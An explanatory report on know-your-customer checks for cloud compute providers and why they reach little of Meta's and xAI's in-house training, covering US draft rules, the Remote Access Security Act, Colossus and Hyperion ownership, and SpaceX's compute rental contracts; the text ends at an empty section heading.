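# Frontier AI developers that run their own data centers: Meta, xAI and the reach of cloud customer checks

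## What does a cloud customer check do, and why does it need a separate provider?

A cloud customer check requires companies that rent out computing power to identify their customers and, in some versions, to tell the government when a customer uses enough to train an advanced AI model. Banks have done similar checks for decades under the name know-your-customer, or KYC. The check depends on one company renting a very large number of chips from another, because the provider must know who the customer is and count the hours it uses in order to bill it. A developer that trains its models on machines it runs itself has no separate provider to do the checking.

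Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, and xAI, the company behind the Grok models, became the standard examples of developers in that position because both trained on their own chips and rented none to outsiders. xAI has been a less clear example since May 2026, when SpaceX, which had acquired it that February, began renting out much of xAI's Colossus site.

### Chips, operations and rented clusters

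Compute is the processing capacity used to train and run AI models. Engineers measure the total used in a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are mostly multiplications and additions. They measure the speed of a chip or group of chips in operations per second (FLOP/s). Regulators have to distinguish between the two because a limit on total use and a limit on speed cover different customers.

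A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its day. A single chip is far too slow for one, so developers connect tens of thousands of specialized chips through a fast network into a cluster that can work on one model at once. During training, the model learns from a large body of data, which can occupy a cluster for months. The finished model then answers users' requests, which is called serving or inference. Serving millions of people also takes a great deal of compute, but it consists of many small jobs that can run in different places.

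Many developers rent their clusters, usually through an arrangement called infrastructure as a service (IaaS). The provider maintains the hardware, and the customer decides what software runs on it. The provider charges by the chip-hour, which is the use of one chip for one hour.

### The check, step by step

Two papers set out the idea in detail. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) adapted banks' know-your-customer procedure to companies that rent out chips. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) worked out what a provider can technically observe and what else it could do for a regulator. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim worked on both papers, so the two form one line of argument rather than independent findings. Neither paper reports a trial of the scheme with a real provider.

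Larkfield, a hypothetical company, asks an American cloud provider for 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days. Heim and colleagues estimated that a customer would need about that many chips for that long, running at 34 percent of their peak speed, to carry out 10²⁶ operations, the reporting threshold for training runs in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. At an assumed price of two dollars per chip-hour, Larkfield's 129.6 million chip-hours would cost about $260 million.

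The provider first checks the company itself. According to Egan and Heim, it might collect proof of incorporation, a registered address, the directors, a tax number, and the names, nationalities and identity documents of the beneficial owners. A beneficial owner is anyone who holds at least 25 percent of the company or exercises substantial control over it. The provider compares all this with government registries, and it asks what Larkfield wants the chips for and whether anyone else will sublet them. It needs to identify the owners because a buyer with something to hide would probably use a shell company.

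Next the provider adds up the customer's computation. It knows the chip-hours from its billing and can convert them into operations, at about 7.7 × 10¹⁷ operations per chip-hour on the figures above. Larkfield would pass half of the threshold on day 45, 80 percent on day 72 and the full 10²⁶ on day 90. Egan and Heim suggest warning the customer at 50 and 80 percent, and ending access if it reaches the threshold without having gone through the identity check. They expect providers to be surprised rarely, because a customer that needs thousands of chips negotiates with a sales team beforehand, and most customers will use either far less than the threshold or far more.

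The estimate that Larkfield would cross the threshold in 90 days depends on the assumed speed of its chips. It implies that each chip delivers about 2.1 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. The H100's usual rating for 16-bit arithmetic is close to 10¹⁵, and at 34 percent of that rating Larkfield would cross the threshold in about 57 days. A provider that works from invoices alone therefore needs an agreed rate for converting chip time into operations. Heim and colleagues describe more exact methods that use the chips' performance counters, memory traffic or power draw.

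The provider then decides whether to report Larkfield. If nothing about the company fits a profile that the government has defined as high-risk, the provider keeps its records and the work goes ahead. The provider reports the case if Larkfield turns out to be a front for a company on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of organizations that American firms need a license to supply with certain goods. Under the export rules that Egan and Heim recommend alongside the check, it would also have to deny Larkfield access to the chips. Other grounds for a report could include money of unclear origin or a request for far more compute than current leading models take.

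The provider cannot tell from any of this what Larkfield is computing. Cloud companies promise not to look at customers' code and data, and total chip-hours give only an upper limit on the size of any one run. Egan and Heim note that experiments and revisions can bring a developer's total compute to two to four times that of the final training run, so a customer that has used 10²⁶ operations may have trained a model with a quarter of that.

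To narrow the gap, Heim and colleagues look at outward signs. They expected a frontier training run in 2024 to keep tens of thousands of chips steadily busy, with regular traffic among them and little to the outside world. In six interviews, commercial providers indicated that they often already collect such data. In published experiments, software trained on similar signals distinguished ten model designs with 95 percent accuracy. However, the experimenters had mostly produced the workloads themselves, and a 5 percent error rate is high when a mistake may send a false report to a regulator. The signs also become less reliable as training methods change. Developers now put a good deal of compute into reinforcement learning, in which a model generates large amounts of output while it learns. Such a run probably looks more like serving a model to users than the runs Heim and colleagues had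 in mind.

A customer can try to avoid detection by splitting a training run between providers. Some bank customers did something similar, known as structuring, when banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day. They broke their payments into smaller ones. Suppose Larkfield trains a model for 45 days with one provider, then copies the half-trained model to another and continues for 45 more. Each provider sees 5 × 10²⁵ operations, half the threshold. But each also sees a cluster running at about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, fast enough to reach the threshold in three months, which is why Heim and colleagues want providers to estimate speed as well as total operations. Providers could also share information about their customers, but American antitrust law may restrict this, and Egan and Heim ask the government for guidance.

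### Why give the job to the provider

Without a provider's records, governments learn about frontier training largely from the developers. Heim and colleagues doubt that these self-reports will stay reliable as the incentives to obscure results grow. A provider keeps a separate record of the same run for ordinary business reasons such as billing, maintenance and fraud detection. If a developer understated a run to the government, its report would not match the provider's invoices.

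There are also far fewer providers with enough chips for frontier training than there are banks, and each typically serves several AI companies. Few customers would exceed the threshold. Egan and Heim proposed starting it at roughly the compute used to train models like OpenAI's GPT-4, which they estimated cost about $50 million to train. Only a handful of models would have met it in 2023. Microsoft, which would have had to carry out such checks, had called for them.

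Renting out chips also allows more control than exporting them. The exporting government cannot recall a chip or control its use once it has left the country, whereas a cloud provider keeps the chip in its own building and can cut the customer off in the middle of a run. When Egan and Heim wrote, Chinese organizations that could not buy advanced American chips could still rent them. Egan and Heim preferred refusing access selectively to banning cloud access altogether, since a ban might drive customers to suppliers outside American reach.

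Heim and colleagues proposed a wider role in which a provider would also protect models against theft and enforce rules, for instance by withholding chips until a developer shows that it has notified the government of a planned training run. They rate keeping records and suspending accounts as highly feasible with existing tools. Without seeing a customer's code or data, a provider cannot currently verify which data the customer trained on or which safety tests it ran.

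The scheme's proponents admit that customers may move to countries with looser rules and that providers may neglect the checks. Someone would therefore have to make sure that providers do the work. The banking precedent for this is discouraging. Egan and Heim recount that American regulators failed to enforce the reporting rules of the Bank Secrecy Act from 1972 to 1985, and that compliance stayed low until a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985.

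The case also rests on Egan and Heim's assumption that hardware costs make it impractical for most AI developers to build and run their own data centers. But companies that can afford to train frontier models may also be able to afford their own data centers, and these are the companies the scheme is meant to monitor.

### When provider and developer are one company

Both papers mention this exception, Egan and Heim in only a few sentences. They thought it could be desirable for large technology companies to monitor their internal use of AI compute and keep records in line with the scheme, and they called for more research. They also warned that covering in-house compute would probably require new legal authority, beyond the presidential order on which they hoped to base the rest of the scheme.

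In their definitions, Heim and colleagues preferred the term "compute provider" to "cloud" partly to include companies that mainly supply themselves, and gave Meta as the example. They insist that a large technology company should not escape the rules by labeling its use "internal provisions" or declining to call itself a customer.

A definition of this kind can place a duty on Meta, but it cannot supply a separate provider to carry out the check. If Larkfield owned its 60,000 chips, the identity check would be pointless because Larkfield would be checking itself. It could still log what its machines do and compare the count with a threshold, but it would be reporting on itself, and the only project it could cut off would be its own. A developer that owns its cluster can file a false report if its management decides to, whereas one that rents must deceive its provider or find one willing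 to lie and risk its own penalty. Much the same is true of a corporate group that keeps its chips in one subsidiary and its AI laboratory in another, since both answer to the same owner even though one may invoice the other.

When discussing how to regulate the providers themselves, Heim and colleagues acknowledge that a provider and developer that are one firm, or close partners, have "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting," because both profit from fast progress. They mention Google, which builds data centers for its own products, and the financial ties of OpenAI to Microsoft and of Anthropic to Amazon. Provider and customer were thus already closely linked in much of the industry in 2024, and with in-house compute they are the same firm.

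For these cases they propose outside scrutiny, a whistleblower scheme and, in the longer term, rules that a company might have to follow to keep its operating license or its access to new chips. These suggestions are sensible, though only in outline. They would supervise the owner of a cluster directly, as would a duty to report any large cluster one owns, which the 2023 executive order also contained. The customer check adds nothing when a developer uses its own cluster, because there is no separate customer to check.

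### The American measures and whom they cover

The closest the United States has come to a general customer check for the cloud began with Executive Order 13984, which President Trump signed on January 19, 2021, the day before his first term ended. The order was a response to foreign hackers who rented American servers for short periods and moved to new ones before investigators could trace them. It directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American infrastructure providers to verify the identity of foreign persons who open or hold accounts. Under the order, providers would have to make these checks only after the department issued a final rule.

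The department published its draft three years later, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The draft also covered a task from the Biden order, Executive Order 14110, which called for providers to report when a foreign person uses their machines to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. It defines a provider as any US person that offers an infrastructure product, including American resellers but not foreign subsidiaries. Providers would also have to require identity checks from their foreign resellers. The product must be "offered to a consumer," and the bureau explains that such a consumer does not control the underlying hardware and contracts with a third party for access to it. A developer that uses in-house compute is neither a provider nor a consumer, because it does not offer an infrastructure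 product to a consumer or contract with a third party for access.

Renting would have made little difference to an American developer, because the checks covered only foreign customers. Providers would have collected names, addresses, payment details and internet addresses from every applicant to identify the foreign ones. They would then have had to verify foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners, and to report large training runs by foreign persons. An American company could have rented a cluster of any size without triggering a report. Its provider would have had to verify its identity only if a foreign person owned at least a quarter of it or exercised substantial control over it, or if it resold part of the account abroad. Heim and colleagues criticized this gap at the time. The Biden order required American developers to report their own large runs, and a check on domestic customers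 would have given the government something to compare those reports with.

According to the law firm Gibson Dunn's briefing *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*, the draft would require a provider to report a foreign customer's transaction that "results or could result" in the training of such a model. The provider could not plead ignorance if it had willfully avoided finding out. The draft left the department to set the technical definition of a large model, including any compute threshold.

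The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argued in *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that the identity checks could divert resources from real cyber defense. It also questioned whether they would stop a group like Volt Typhoon, Chinese state-backed hackers who had used valid accounts and gone undetected for a long time. This objection is stronger against a rule that covers every small rented server than against a check on customers like Larkfield, who cannot obtain 60,000 chips with a throwaway account. Even then, a patient state could set up a convincing front company.

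Comments closed on April 29, 2024, and there is no sign of a final rule or formal withdrawal since. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, listed the draft as not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. VOVE ID's *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers*, a 2026 article by an identity-check company, still described the final rule as yet to come. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, which removed the instruction behind the reports on AI training, but the identification of foreign customers rests on the older order.

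Congress has tried to address foreign cloud customers through export controls. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the government restrict shipments of sensitive technology but does not explicitly address access over a network, according to the Office of Senator Dave McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025). McCormick, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, introduced a Senate bill to close that gap on December 17, 2025. The House passed its own version by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to The Lobby's bill tracker, *Remote Access Security Act*. Both bills went to the Senate Banking Committee. In June 2026, Congress Docket's tracker, *Remote Access Security Act*, listed no action on the House bill after January 13, and wtfvote.us' *Remote Access Security Act* listed the Senate bill as still in committee.

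The House text of the *Remote Access Security Act*, a bill in the U.S. Congress, would let the Commerce Department regulate remote access to controlled items such as advanced chips. The bill defines remote access as use by a foreign person, through the internet or a cloud service, from somewhere other than where the hardware is, if the Secretary of Commerce determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. It does not define a cloud provider or require companies to identify their customers. But a company that supplied access in breach of the rules would risk penalties, and the definition covers negligent as well as deliberate access, so a cloud company would have good reason to learn who its foreign customers are. An American developer that trains in the United States would fall outside the bill whether it rented or owned its machines.

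## Whose machines do Meta and xAI train on?

xAI built two large computing sites in Memphis, Tennessee, and now trains its Grok models at the newer one. It runs the machines there itself, although it leases some of the chips from an investment firm. Meta runs large data centers of its own, but it holds only a fifth of its biggest planned campus and rents a growing amount of capacity from cloud companies. Neither developer simply owns all the machines it uses.

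One company can own a data center's building, power and cooling systems, another can own the chips, and a third can run the machines. The company that runs the machines matters most for a customer check, because it can see how much computing each user does. A developer that leases a building or chips but runs the machines itself has no provider to check it. If it rents time on a cloud company's cluster, that company can check it, however many machines the developer has of its own.

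### xAI's two sites

Colossus 1 occupies a former Electrolux factory in Memphis. Construction began on April 24, 2024, according to *Colossus 1*, an entry in the research group Epoch AI's directory of AI data centers. xAI had 25,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips there by August 11 and 100,000 by September 2. By February 2025 it had 150,000 H100s and 50,000 H200s, a version with more memory, and in July it added 30,000 of the newer GB200s, for a total of 230,000 chips. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gave a similar figure of more than 220,000 in May 2026, when it agreed to rent the whole site.

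The mixture of chip types makes it harder to convert chip time into operations. By Epoch AI's figures, a GB200 does about two and a half times as much computing as an H100 in the same time, so two customers with the same number of chip-hours may have done very different amounts.

xAI started on a second site before it had finished filling the first. On March 7, 2025, it bought a warehouse of about a million square feet in Memphis and two neighboring plots of land, as Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou reported in *xAI's Colossus 2* (2025), an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis. The timeline in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* has a first group of 110,000 GB200s in place by about October 19, 2025, a second group of 110,000 GB300s by April 6, 2026, and at least 220,000 more GB300s by June 15. Epoch AI works out these dates partly from satellite images and partly from SpaceX's share-offering documents.

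By June, Colossus 2 had about 946 megawatts of IT power (power for computing equipment), close to the output of a large nuclear reactor. Epoch AI rates its chips as equivalent to 1.1 million H100s, four times the figure for Colossus 1. If all of Colossus 2 worked on one model at the efficiency assumed for Larkfield, the hypothetical cloud customer, it would reach 10²⁶ operations in about five days, compared with Larkfield's 90.

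SpaceX's own totals are less detailed. Its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a document for investors filed on June 1, gave the combined capacity of the two sites as about 1.0 gigawatt. Its second-quarter report gave 1.4 gigawatts, according to The Decoder's *SpaceX's ambitious compute goals could require over two million Nvidia Rubin GPUs*. Epoch AI's estimates for June add up to about 1.3 gigawatts.

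The Decoder also reported a count of roughly 540,000 chips, including planned ones, from SpaceX's filings. This seems to omit the 130,000 chips that xAI added to Colossus 1 after its first 100,000, which would bring the total to about 670,000. The fleet may soon exceed all these numbers, since Elon Musk told investors that capacity should be closer to ten gigawatts than to five by the end of 2027.

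In June 2026, SpaceX said it was training Grok-5, xAI's next model, at Colossus 2. xAI shares the chips there with Anthropic and with Cursor, a maker of AI coding tools. xAI no longer uses Colossus 1, because SpaceX has rented all of it to Anthropic.

### The chips that xAI leases

SpaceX told investors that it owns and operates its clusters, but three leases complicate this claim. In *Elon Musk's best friend could make more than $100 billion*, Roytburg (2026) traced them through SpaceX's filings. An xAI subsidiary called CTC signed the leases with Valor Equity Partners, an investment firm, in October 2025, January 2026 and April 2026. CTC sold chips to Valor and leased them back for use in its own data centers. Valor's founder, Antonio Gracias, sits on SpaceX's board.

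The payments total $6.6 billion to $7.0 billion for each lease, or about $20.2 billion altogether. SpaceX or one of its subsidiaries guarantees the payments. By the end of April 2026, xAI's subsidiaries had paid $2.8 billion.

A financing vehicle called Valor Compute Infrastructure buys hardware for such deals with other investors' money. A weak source, crypto.news' *SpaceX related party maze puts Valor and Musk in creditors spotlight*, which partly repeats other outlets' summaries, reported that the investment firm Apollo had announced $3.5 billion in financing for the vehicle. The money was to go toward a $5.4 billion purchase of hardware, including GB200s, for lease to an xAI subsidiary. If one of the three leases covers that hardware, xAI will pay between 22 and 29 percent more than the equipment cost.

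The same article cites a Bloomberg report that xAI would lease chips for five years under a deal financed with about $7.5 billion in equity and up to $12.5 billion in debt. Nvidia would contribute up to $2 billion of the equity, so it would profit both from selling the chips and, as a part-owner, from leasing them to xAI.

Accountants treat a sale and leaseback as a sale only if the buyer gains control of the asset. PwC, SpaceX's auditor, concluded that CTC had kept effective control of the chips, according to Roytburg. SpaceX therefore has to record the arrangement as a loan secured by the chips, and about $9 billion of such debt appears on its balance sheet. Roytburg infers that SpaceX and xAI had hoped to keep the debt off the books and that PwC refused. Neither SpaceX nor Valor answered her request for comment.

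PwC's accounting conclusion also matters for oversight. Valor formally owns the hardware but behaves like a lender. It knows who its customer is and how much hardware it has supplied. The filing expresses the leases as total payments over their lives. If those totals do not vary with use, Valor, unlike a cloud provider, has no need to record how long xAI ran the chips.

Valor would also be a poor monitor of its customer, because the man who leads Valor helps govern that customer. Robert Willens, an accounting expert at Columbia Business School, pointed out to Roytburg that SpaceX describes its terms with Tesla, another Musk company, as no less favorable than an unrelated party would get. SpaceX gives no such assurance about the Valor leases.

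It is unclear which chips each lease covers. CTC signed the first lease in the month the first Colossus 2 chips were in place, so at least some of the leased hardware is probably at that site. Epoch AI lists SpaceX's AI business as the owner of the chips at both sites, which fits the accounting better than the contracts.

### Meta's campuses and the Hyperion venture

Meta trained Llama 3 in 2024 on clusters of 24,576 H100s, each about a quarter the size of Colossus 1 that September. It has since followed the Llama models with the Muse line. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called Muse Wonder "our first frontier model" when the company reported its results for the quarter to September 2026 (Meta, 2026).

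Meta is now building much larger campuses. Prometheus should reach 1 gigawatt and Hyperion up to 5, according to Tom's Hardware's *Meta reportedly plans to rent out its AI compute*. These figures are design sizes, not running capacity. The property news site Bisnow reported an initial plan of 2 gigawatts for Hyperion, with construction continuing through 2030.

Meta buys chips for its data centers from several suppliers, including Nvidia and AMD, whose agreements with Meta total roughly $110 billion. It has also announced four generations of its own chip, MTIA, which runs finished models rather than training them.

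Meta is a minority owner of Hyperion, its data center in Richland Parish, Louisiana. On October 21, 2025, Meta (2025) announced a joint venture in which funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital hold 80 percent and Meta holds 20 percent. The partners agreed to split the development costs of about $27 billion in the same proportions, or about $21.6 billion for Blue Owl's funds and $5.4 billion for Meta. Meta contributed land and unfinished construction. Blue Owl's funds contributed about $7 billion in cash, and Meta received a one-time payment of about $3 billion. Blue Owl is raising part of its money by selling debt to the bond manager PIMCO and other investors.

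The $27 billion pays for buildings and long-lived power, cooling and network equipment, but not for the chips, which Meta will presumably buy and install itself.

Meta will lease the whole campus once it is built. The leases run for four years at first, with options to extend, whereas Bisnow reports that leases on this scale usually last at least ten. A building designed around one tenant may be hard to let if that tenant leaves, so Meta gave the venture a residual value guarantee. If Meta ends or declines to renew a lease during the first 16 years of operation, it may have to make a cash payment that depends on what the campus is then worth. The payment is capped but could be large.

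The arrangement keeps Hyperion largely off Meta's balance sheet, according to Data Center Frontier's *Meta’s $27B Hyperion Campus*. If Roytburg is right about xAI's aims, xAI wanted the same result for its chips but didn't get it. The two deals still have a similar effect on oversight. The joint venture formally operates the campus, but Meta manages the construction and the property. Blue Owl is a more independent landlord than Valor, but as an investor it has little reason to know what its tenant computes.

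### What Meta rents

Meta also buys computing from neoclouds, companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. Tom's Hardware put these commitments at roughly $48 billion. Meta expanded its agreement with CoreWeave to $21 billion in April 2026, and its contracts with Nebius are worth up to $27 billion, so the total is a maximum. CoreWeave and Nebius are providers in the full sense, since they own or control the chips and bill Meta for using them.

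Ontiveros, Kan and Brookhart (2026) counted capacity instead of money in *Meta Compute*, another SemiAnalysis article. They estimated that Meta signed contracts for over 5 gigawatts in the first half of 2026, more than three times what SpaceX had running that summer. They put Meta's deals since early 2024 at nearly 10 gigawatts and concluded that outside companies now supply most of its new capacity. These estimates come from SemiAnalysis's own commercial model, so readers have to take them largely on trust.

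Those 5 gigawatts combine cloud contracts with colocation, in which a customer leases space, power and cooling in someone else's building and installs its own chips. A colocation landlord knows how much electricity its tenant draws but doesn't run the tenant's machines. Only the cloud contracts would put Meta in Larkfield's position, and the published total does not separate them from colocation.

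These totals also don't show where Meta trained any particular Muse model. Ontiveros, Kan and Brookhart believe that most of the new capacity goes to Meta Superintelligence Labs, the group that develops Meta's most advanced models. If outside companies supply most of that capacity, Meta probably uses rented machines for some of its work on Muse. That work could be experiments or answering users' requests rather than the main training run. SpaceX, by contrast, has named the training site for Grok-5.

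| Site or contract | Date | Chips | Power | Owner of the building | Owner of the chips | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | September 2024 | 100,000 H100 | 139 MW | xAI, by SpaceX's account | xAI | xAI |
| Colossus 1 | June 2026 | About 230,000 H100, H200 and GB200 | 340 MW | SpaceX, by its own account | SpaceX | SpaceX, for Anthropic |
| Colossus 2 | June 2026 | About 440,000 GB200 and GB300 | 946 MW | SpaceX; xAI bought the warehouse in 2025 | SpaceX, with some probably on lease from Valor | SpaceX |
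| Prometheus | July 2026 | Count unclear | 1 GW by design | Presumably Meta | Presumably Meta | Meta |
| Hyperion | Under construction | Not part of the venture's budget | 2 GW at first, possibly over 5 GW | Blue Owl funds 80 percent, Meta 20 percent | Presumably Meta | Meta, as tenant and property manager |
| CoreWeave and Nebius contracts | July 2026 | Count unclear | Unclear | The providers or their landlords | The providers or their financiers | The providers |

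### Why build instead of renting?

SpaceX's argument for building its own data centers rests largely on speed. It reported that it got the first Colossus 1 cluster running in 122 days and the first Colossus 2 cluster in 91. It compared these times with an industry benchmark of about two years for a 100-megawatt data center on empty land. The 122-day figure is consistent with Epoch AI's dates, which put 131 days between the start of construction and the arrival of 100,000 chips.

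SpaceX's figure of 91 days is harder to reconcile with other evidence. If Epoch AI is right about when the first Colossus 2 cluster was running, that was 226 days after xAI bought the warehouse, so SpaceX must have started counting well after the purchase. SpaceX's benchmark also favors xAI, which began with an existing building at both sites. In a closer comparison, Ontiveros and colleagues found in 2025 that xAI had installed 200 megawatts of cooling in about six months, while the same work had taken Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI 15 months. That comparison still measures how quickly the building was ready for chips, not how quickly the chips were running.

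Renting is faster if a provider already has a large enough cluster free. If the provider would have to build one first, a developer that can build faster saves time by building its own. This was probably xAI's position in 2024, when few clusters of 100,000 chips existed anywhere. For Meta, speed has been a reason to rent. Tom's Hardware reported that Meta turned to CoreWeave and Nebius because its own construction could not keep up with demand. Meta has also tried to build faster by using tent-like data centers, which Ontiveros, Kan and Brookhart describe as quick to put up but perhaps of lower quality.

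Building a data center is cheaper than renting when the chips will stay busy for years. Epoch AI estimated that Colossus 1 had cost $5.3 billion when it held 100,000 H100s, or $53,000 for each chip with its share of the building. At the two dollars per chip-hour assumed for Larkfield, renting one chip around the clock costs $17,520 a year. Buying would therefore pay for itself in about three years, or somewhat longer counting electricity and staff. A chip that is busy half the time would take about six years, and by then much faster ones would be on sale. Larkfield needs its 60,000 chips for only 90 days, so renting them for $260 million would be far cheaper than spending about $3.2 billion on a data center.

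An owner also avoids the provider's markup. Ontiveros and colleagues put an ordinary provider's gross margin at about 30 percent in 2026, so the customer pays about $1.43 for every dollar of the provider's direct costs.

SpaceX claims a further saving from building cheaply. According to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing*, an earlier draft of the filing gave a cost of $2.7 million per megawatt for the first two Colossus 2 clusters, about a quarter of the industry benchmark. Morningstar calculated that Anthropic's rent would repay SpaceX's spending on AI infrastructure in under a month, which is very unlikely because the $2.7 million almost certainly excludes the chips. Epoch AI estimates the cost of all of Colossus 2, including chips, at $35.8 billion, or about $38 million per megawatt.

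According to a SemiAnalysis breakdown that SpaceX quotes, construction makes up about 30 percent of the capital cost for most AI companies, and processors and other computing equipment make up about 70 percent. xAI would more realistically save roughly 22 percent of the total if it builds for a quarter of the usual price. That is a lot of money, but xAI still has to buy its chips from Nvidia, as its rivals do. At the same 30 to 70 ratio, Meta's $27 billion Hyperion campus would need some $63 billion of computing equipment.

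Borrowing costs can offset much of this saving. Roytburg found that xAI had issued secured notes at 12.5 percent interest, a rate that lenders normally demand from companies in financial trouble. A cloud provider with better credit could finance the same chips for less.

xAI did not keep its whole fleet busy either. SpaceX was able to rent out all of Colossus 1 while assuring investors that it had enough capacity left for its own models. The cost argument suits Meta better, because its advertising and content recommendation systems also need a great deal of computing, both to train and to run. If a training run ends early, these systems can take over some of the chips. Meta can also afford to build. In April 2026 it forecast capital spending of $125 billion to $145 billion for the year.

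A developer that builds its own data center also decides how the site works. SpaceX credits part of its speed to its own designs for liquid cooling, dense racks and networks, and it plans to make chips with Tesla and Intel in a project called Terafab. For now, its clusters run on standard Nvidia chips, so it mainly controls the design of the building and the connections between machines. Meta has gone further with its MTIA chips, but these are for serving models and give it little reason to own the clusters it trains on. Hyperion suggests that a company can keep much of this control without owning the building, since Meta manages the construction for a venture in which it has a minority share.

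Secrecy may be another motive, since a company that runs its own cluster keeps a provider's staff away from its work, but there is little evidence for this. SpaceX cites speed, cost and control of the hardware, and Meta said it made the Hyperion deal because it needed speed and flexibility. xAI also now shares Colossus 2 with Anthropic, a direct competitor, which suggests that it doesn't regard outsiders on the site as an unacceptable risk.

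Both companies have also had to disclose a good deal to raise capital. To sell shares, SpaceX disclosed the number and type of many of its chips, the power of its clusters and where it trains Grok-5, although it removed the construction cost from the later draft. Meta published the ownership, budget and lease terms of Hyperion. Investors want to know what a data center costs and who will pay for it, and have much less use for a log of chip-hours.

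## Do Meta and xAI still rent nothing to outsiders, and what could a customer check reach now?

xAI's owner now rents out computing on a very large scale. SpaceX has signed contracts with Anthropic, with Google and with Reflection, a start-up that develops models for anyone to download. It has also announced a contract with a customer it has not named. Meta has discussed a similar business since July 2026, but there is no sign that it had signed a contract to rent out machines by early December. A customer check could therefore cover much of the computing at Colossus, though not the training of Grok, and it could reach Meta only when Meta is someone else's customer.

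### SpaceX's contracts

Anthropic is SpaceX's largest tenant. Under the original terms, which SpaceX disclosed in its May prospectus (extract in Willison, 2026), Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee in May and June 2026 while SpaceX brought the capacity into service. *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) gave the total. *Beyond rockets and satellites, SpaceX is quietly building an AI compute business* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) put the number of chips at roughly 325,000. Anthropic's figure of more than 220,000 covered only Colossus 1, so about 100,000 of the chips must be at Colossus 2.

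Later figures are much higher because the two companies kept enlarging the deal. When Anthropic filed its own prospectus on October 26, it had agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion through 2029, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026). The monthly fee would reach about $3.1 billion once SpaceX had delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected in December. In September, Reuters had reported a figure of $84.5 billion from a confidential version of the prospectus.

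The $120.5 billion is a maximum. Anthropic cannot cancel one agreement before January 2027 or the other before March 2027, but after that either side can leave on 90 days' notice. If either side gave notice as early as possible, the contracts would end around late April and late June, and Anthropic would have paid less than $22 billion from December onward. According to an unconfirmed summary of a meeting with analysts that circulated on X in November, the arrangement would end by mid-2027. Musk replied that SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back but that he expected the opposite.

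Google will pay $920 million a month for about 110,000 Nvidia chips, plus processors and memory. Reports of this contract also differ, but the differences are easy to resolve. The total in The Straits Times' *SpaceX inks $38.7 billion computing power deal with Google* (2026) is in Singapore dollars and equals about US$30 billion. The same article says payments started in October 2025, which must be an error. The 33 months from October 2026 to June 2029 come to $30.4 billion, whereas a 2025 start would bring the total to about $41 billion. A Reuters report, *Musk says Google is interested in renting more computing capacity from SpaceX* (2026), gives the 2026 date. That report appeared on November 28, and there is no evidence that an extension has been signed since.

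Reflection has a smaller contract. It pays $150 million a month for GB300 chips and other hardware at Colossus 2, according to Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX*.

In September, SpaceX announced a further deal worth about $1.11 billion a month from December 1 but did not name the customer, according to Asianet Newsable's *SpaceX Stock Chases 3-Week Winning Streak*. The customer may be Anthropic again. Anthropic's ceiling rose by $36 billion between the confidential prospectus and the public one, and $1.11 billion a month from December 2026 would reach that total by the summer of 2029. Nobody has confirmed this, but adding the unnamed contract to Anthropic's could count the same chips twice.

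SpaceX has also held talks with the Pentagon about data center capacity worth billions of dollars. *SpaceX reportedly eyes Pentagon AI infrastructure deal* (Chen, 2026) noted in July that the talks could still fall through, and no signed contract has surfaced since.

| Customer | Site | Chips | Monthly fee | Term | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, terms of May 2026 | Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 | About 325,000 | $1.25 billion | To May 2029 | 90 days |
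| Anthropic, terms of October 2026 | Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 | Count unclear | About $3.1 billion at full capacity | To 2029 | 90 days, after January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other |
| Google | Unclear | About 110,000 | $920 million | October 2026 to June 2029 | 90 days, from 2027 |
| Reflection | Colossus 2 | GB300s, count unclear | $150 million | July 2026 through 2029 | 90 days, after the first three months |
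| Unnamed customer, possibly Anthropic | Unclear | Unclear | About $1.11 billion | From December 2026 | Unclear |
| Pentagon | No signed contract | | | | |

### How much of SpaceX's AI revenue is rent?

SpaceX's AI business took in $7.56 billion in the third quarter of 2026, just over half of the company's total revenue of $14.58 billion, according to *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026). The AI figure combines rent from outside customers with income from Grok and the social network X, and SpaceX's published results do not show the rent separately.

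SpaceX reported that one company, "Customer B," supplied 34.5 percent of its third-quarter revenue, or about $5.0 billion. Infobae reported that this customer pays the AI division, and that a person familiar with the matter had identified it to Bloomberg as Anthropic. Anthropic declined to comment. If Bloomberg's source is right, Anthropic provided two thirds of the division's revenue and was already paying about $1.7 billion a month, well above the fee set in May. Adding Reflection's payments would give a rough estimate of $5.5 billion in rent for the quarter, nearly three quarters of the division's revenue. Google had not yet started paying.

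The share had been lower in the second quarter, when new cloud contracts brought in $1.6 billion of the division's $2.56 billion (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Those contracts were worth $14.1 billion in contracted sales, far less than the $70 billion or more that SpaceX had announced for Anthropic and Google together. The $14.1 billion probably excludes payments that the customers could avoid by canceling.

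### Why SpaceX had chips to spare

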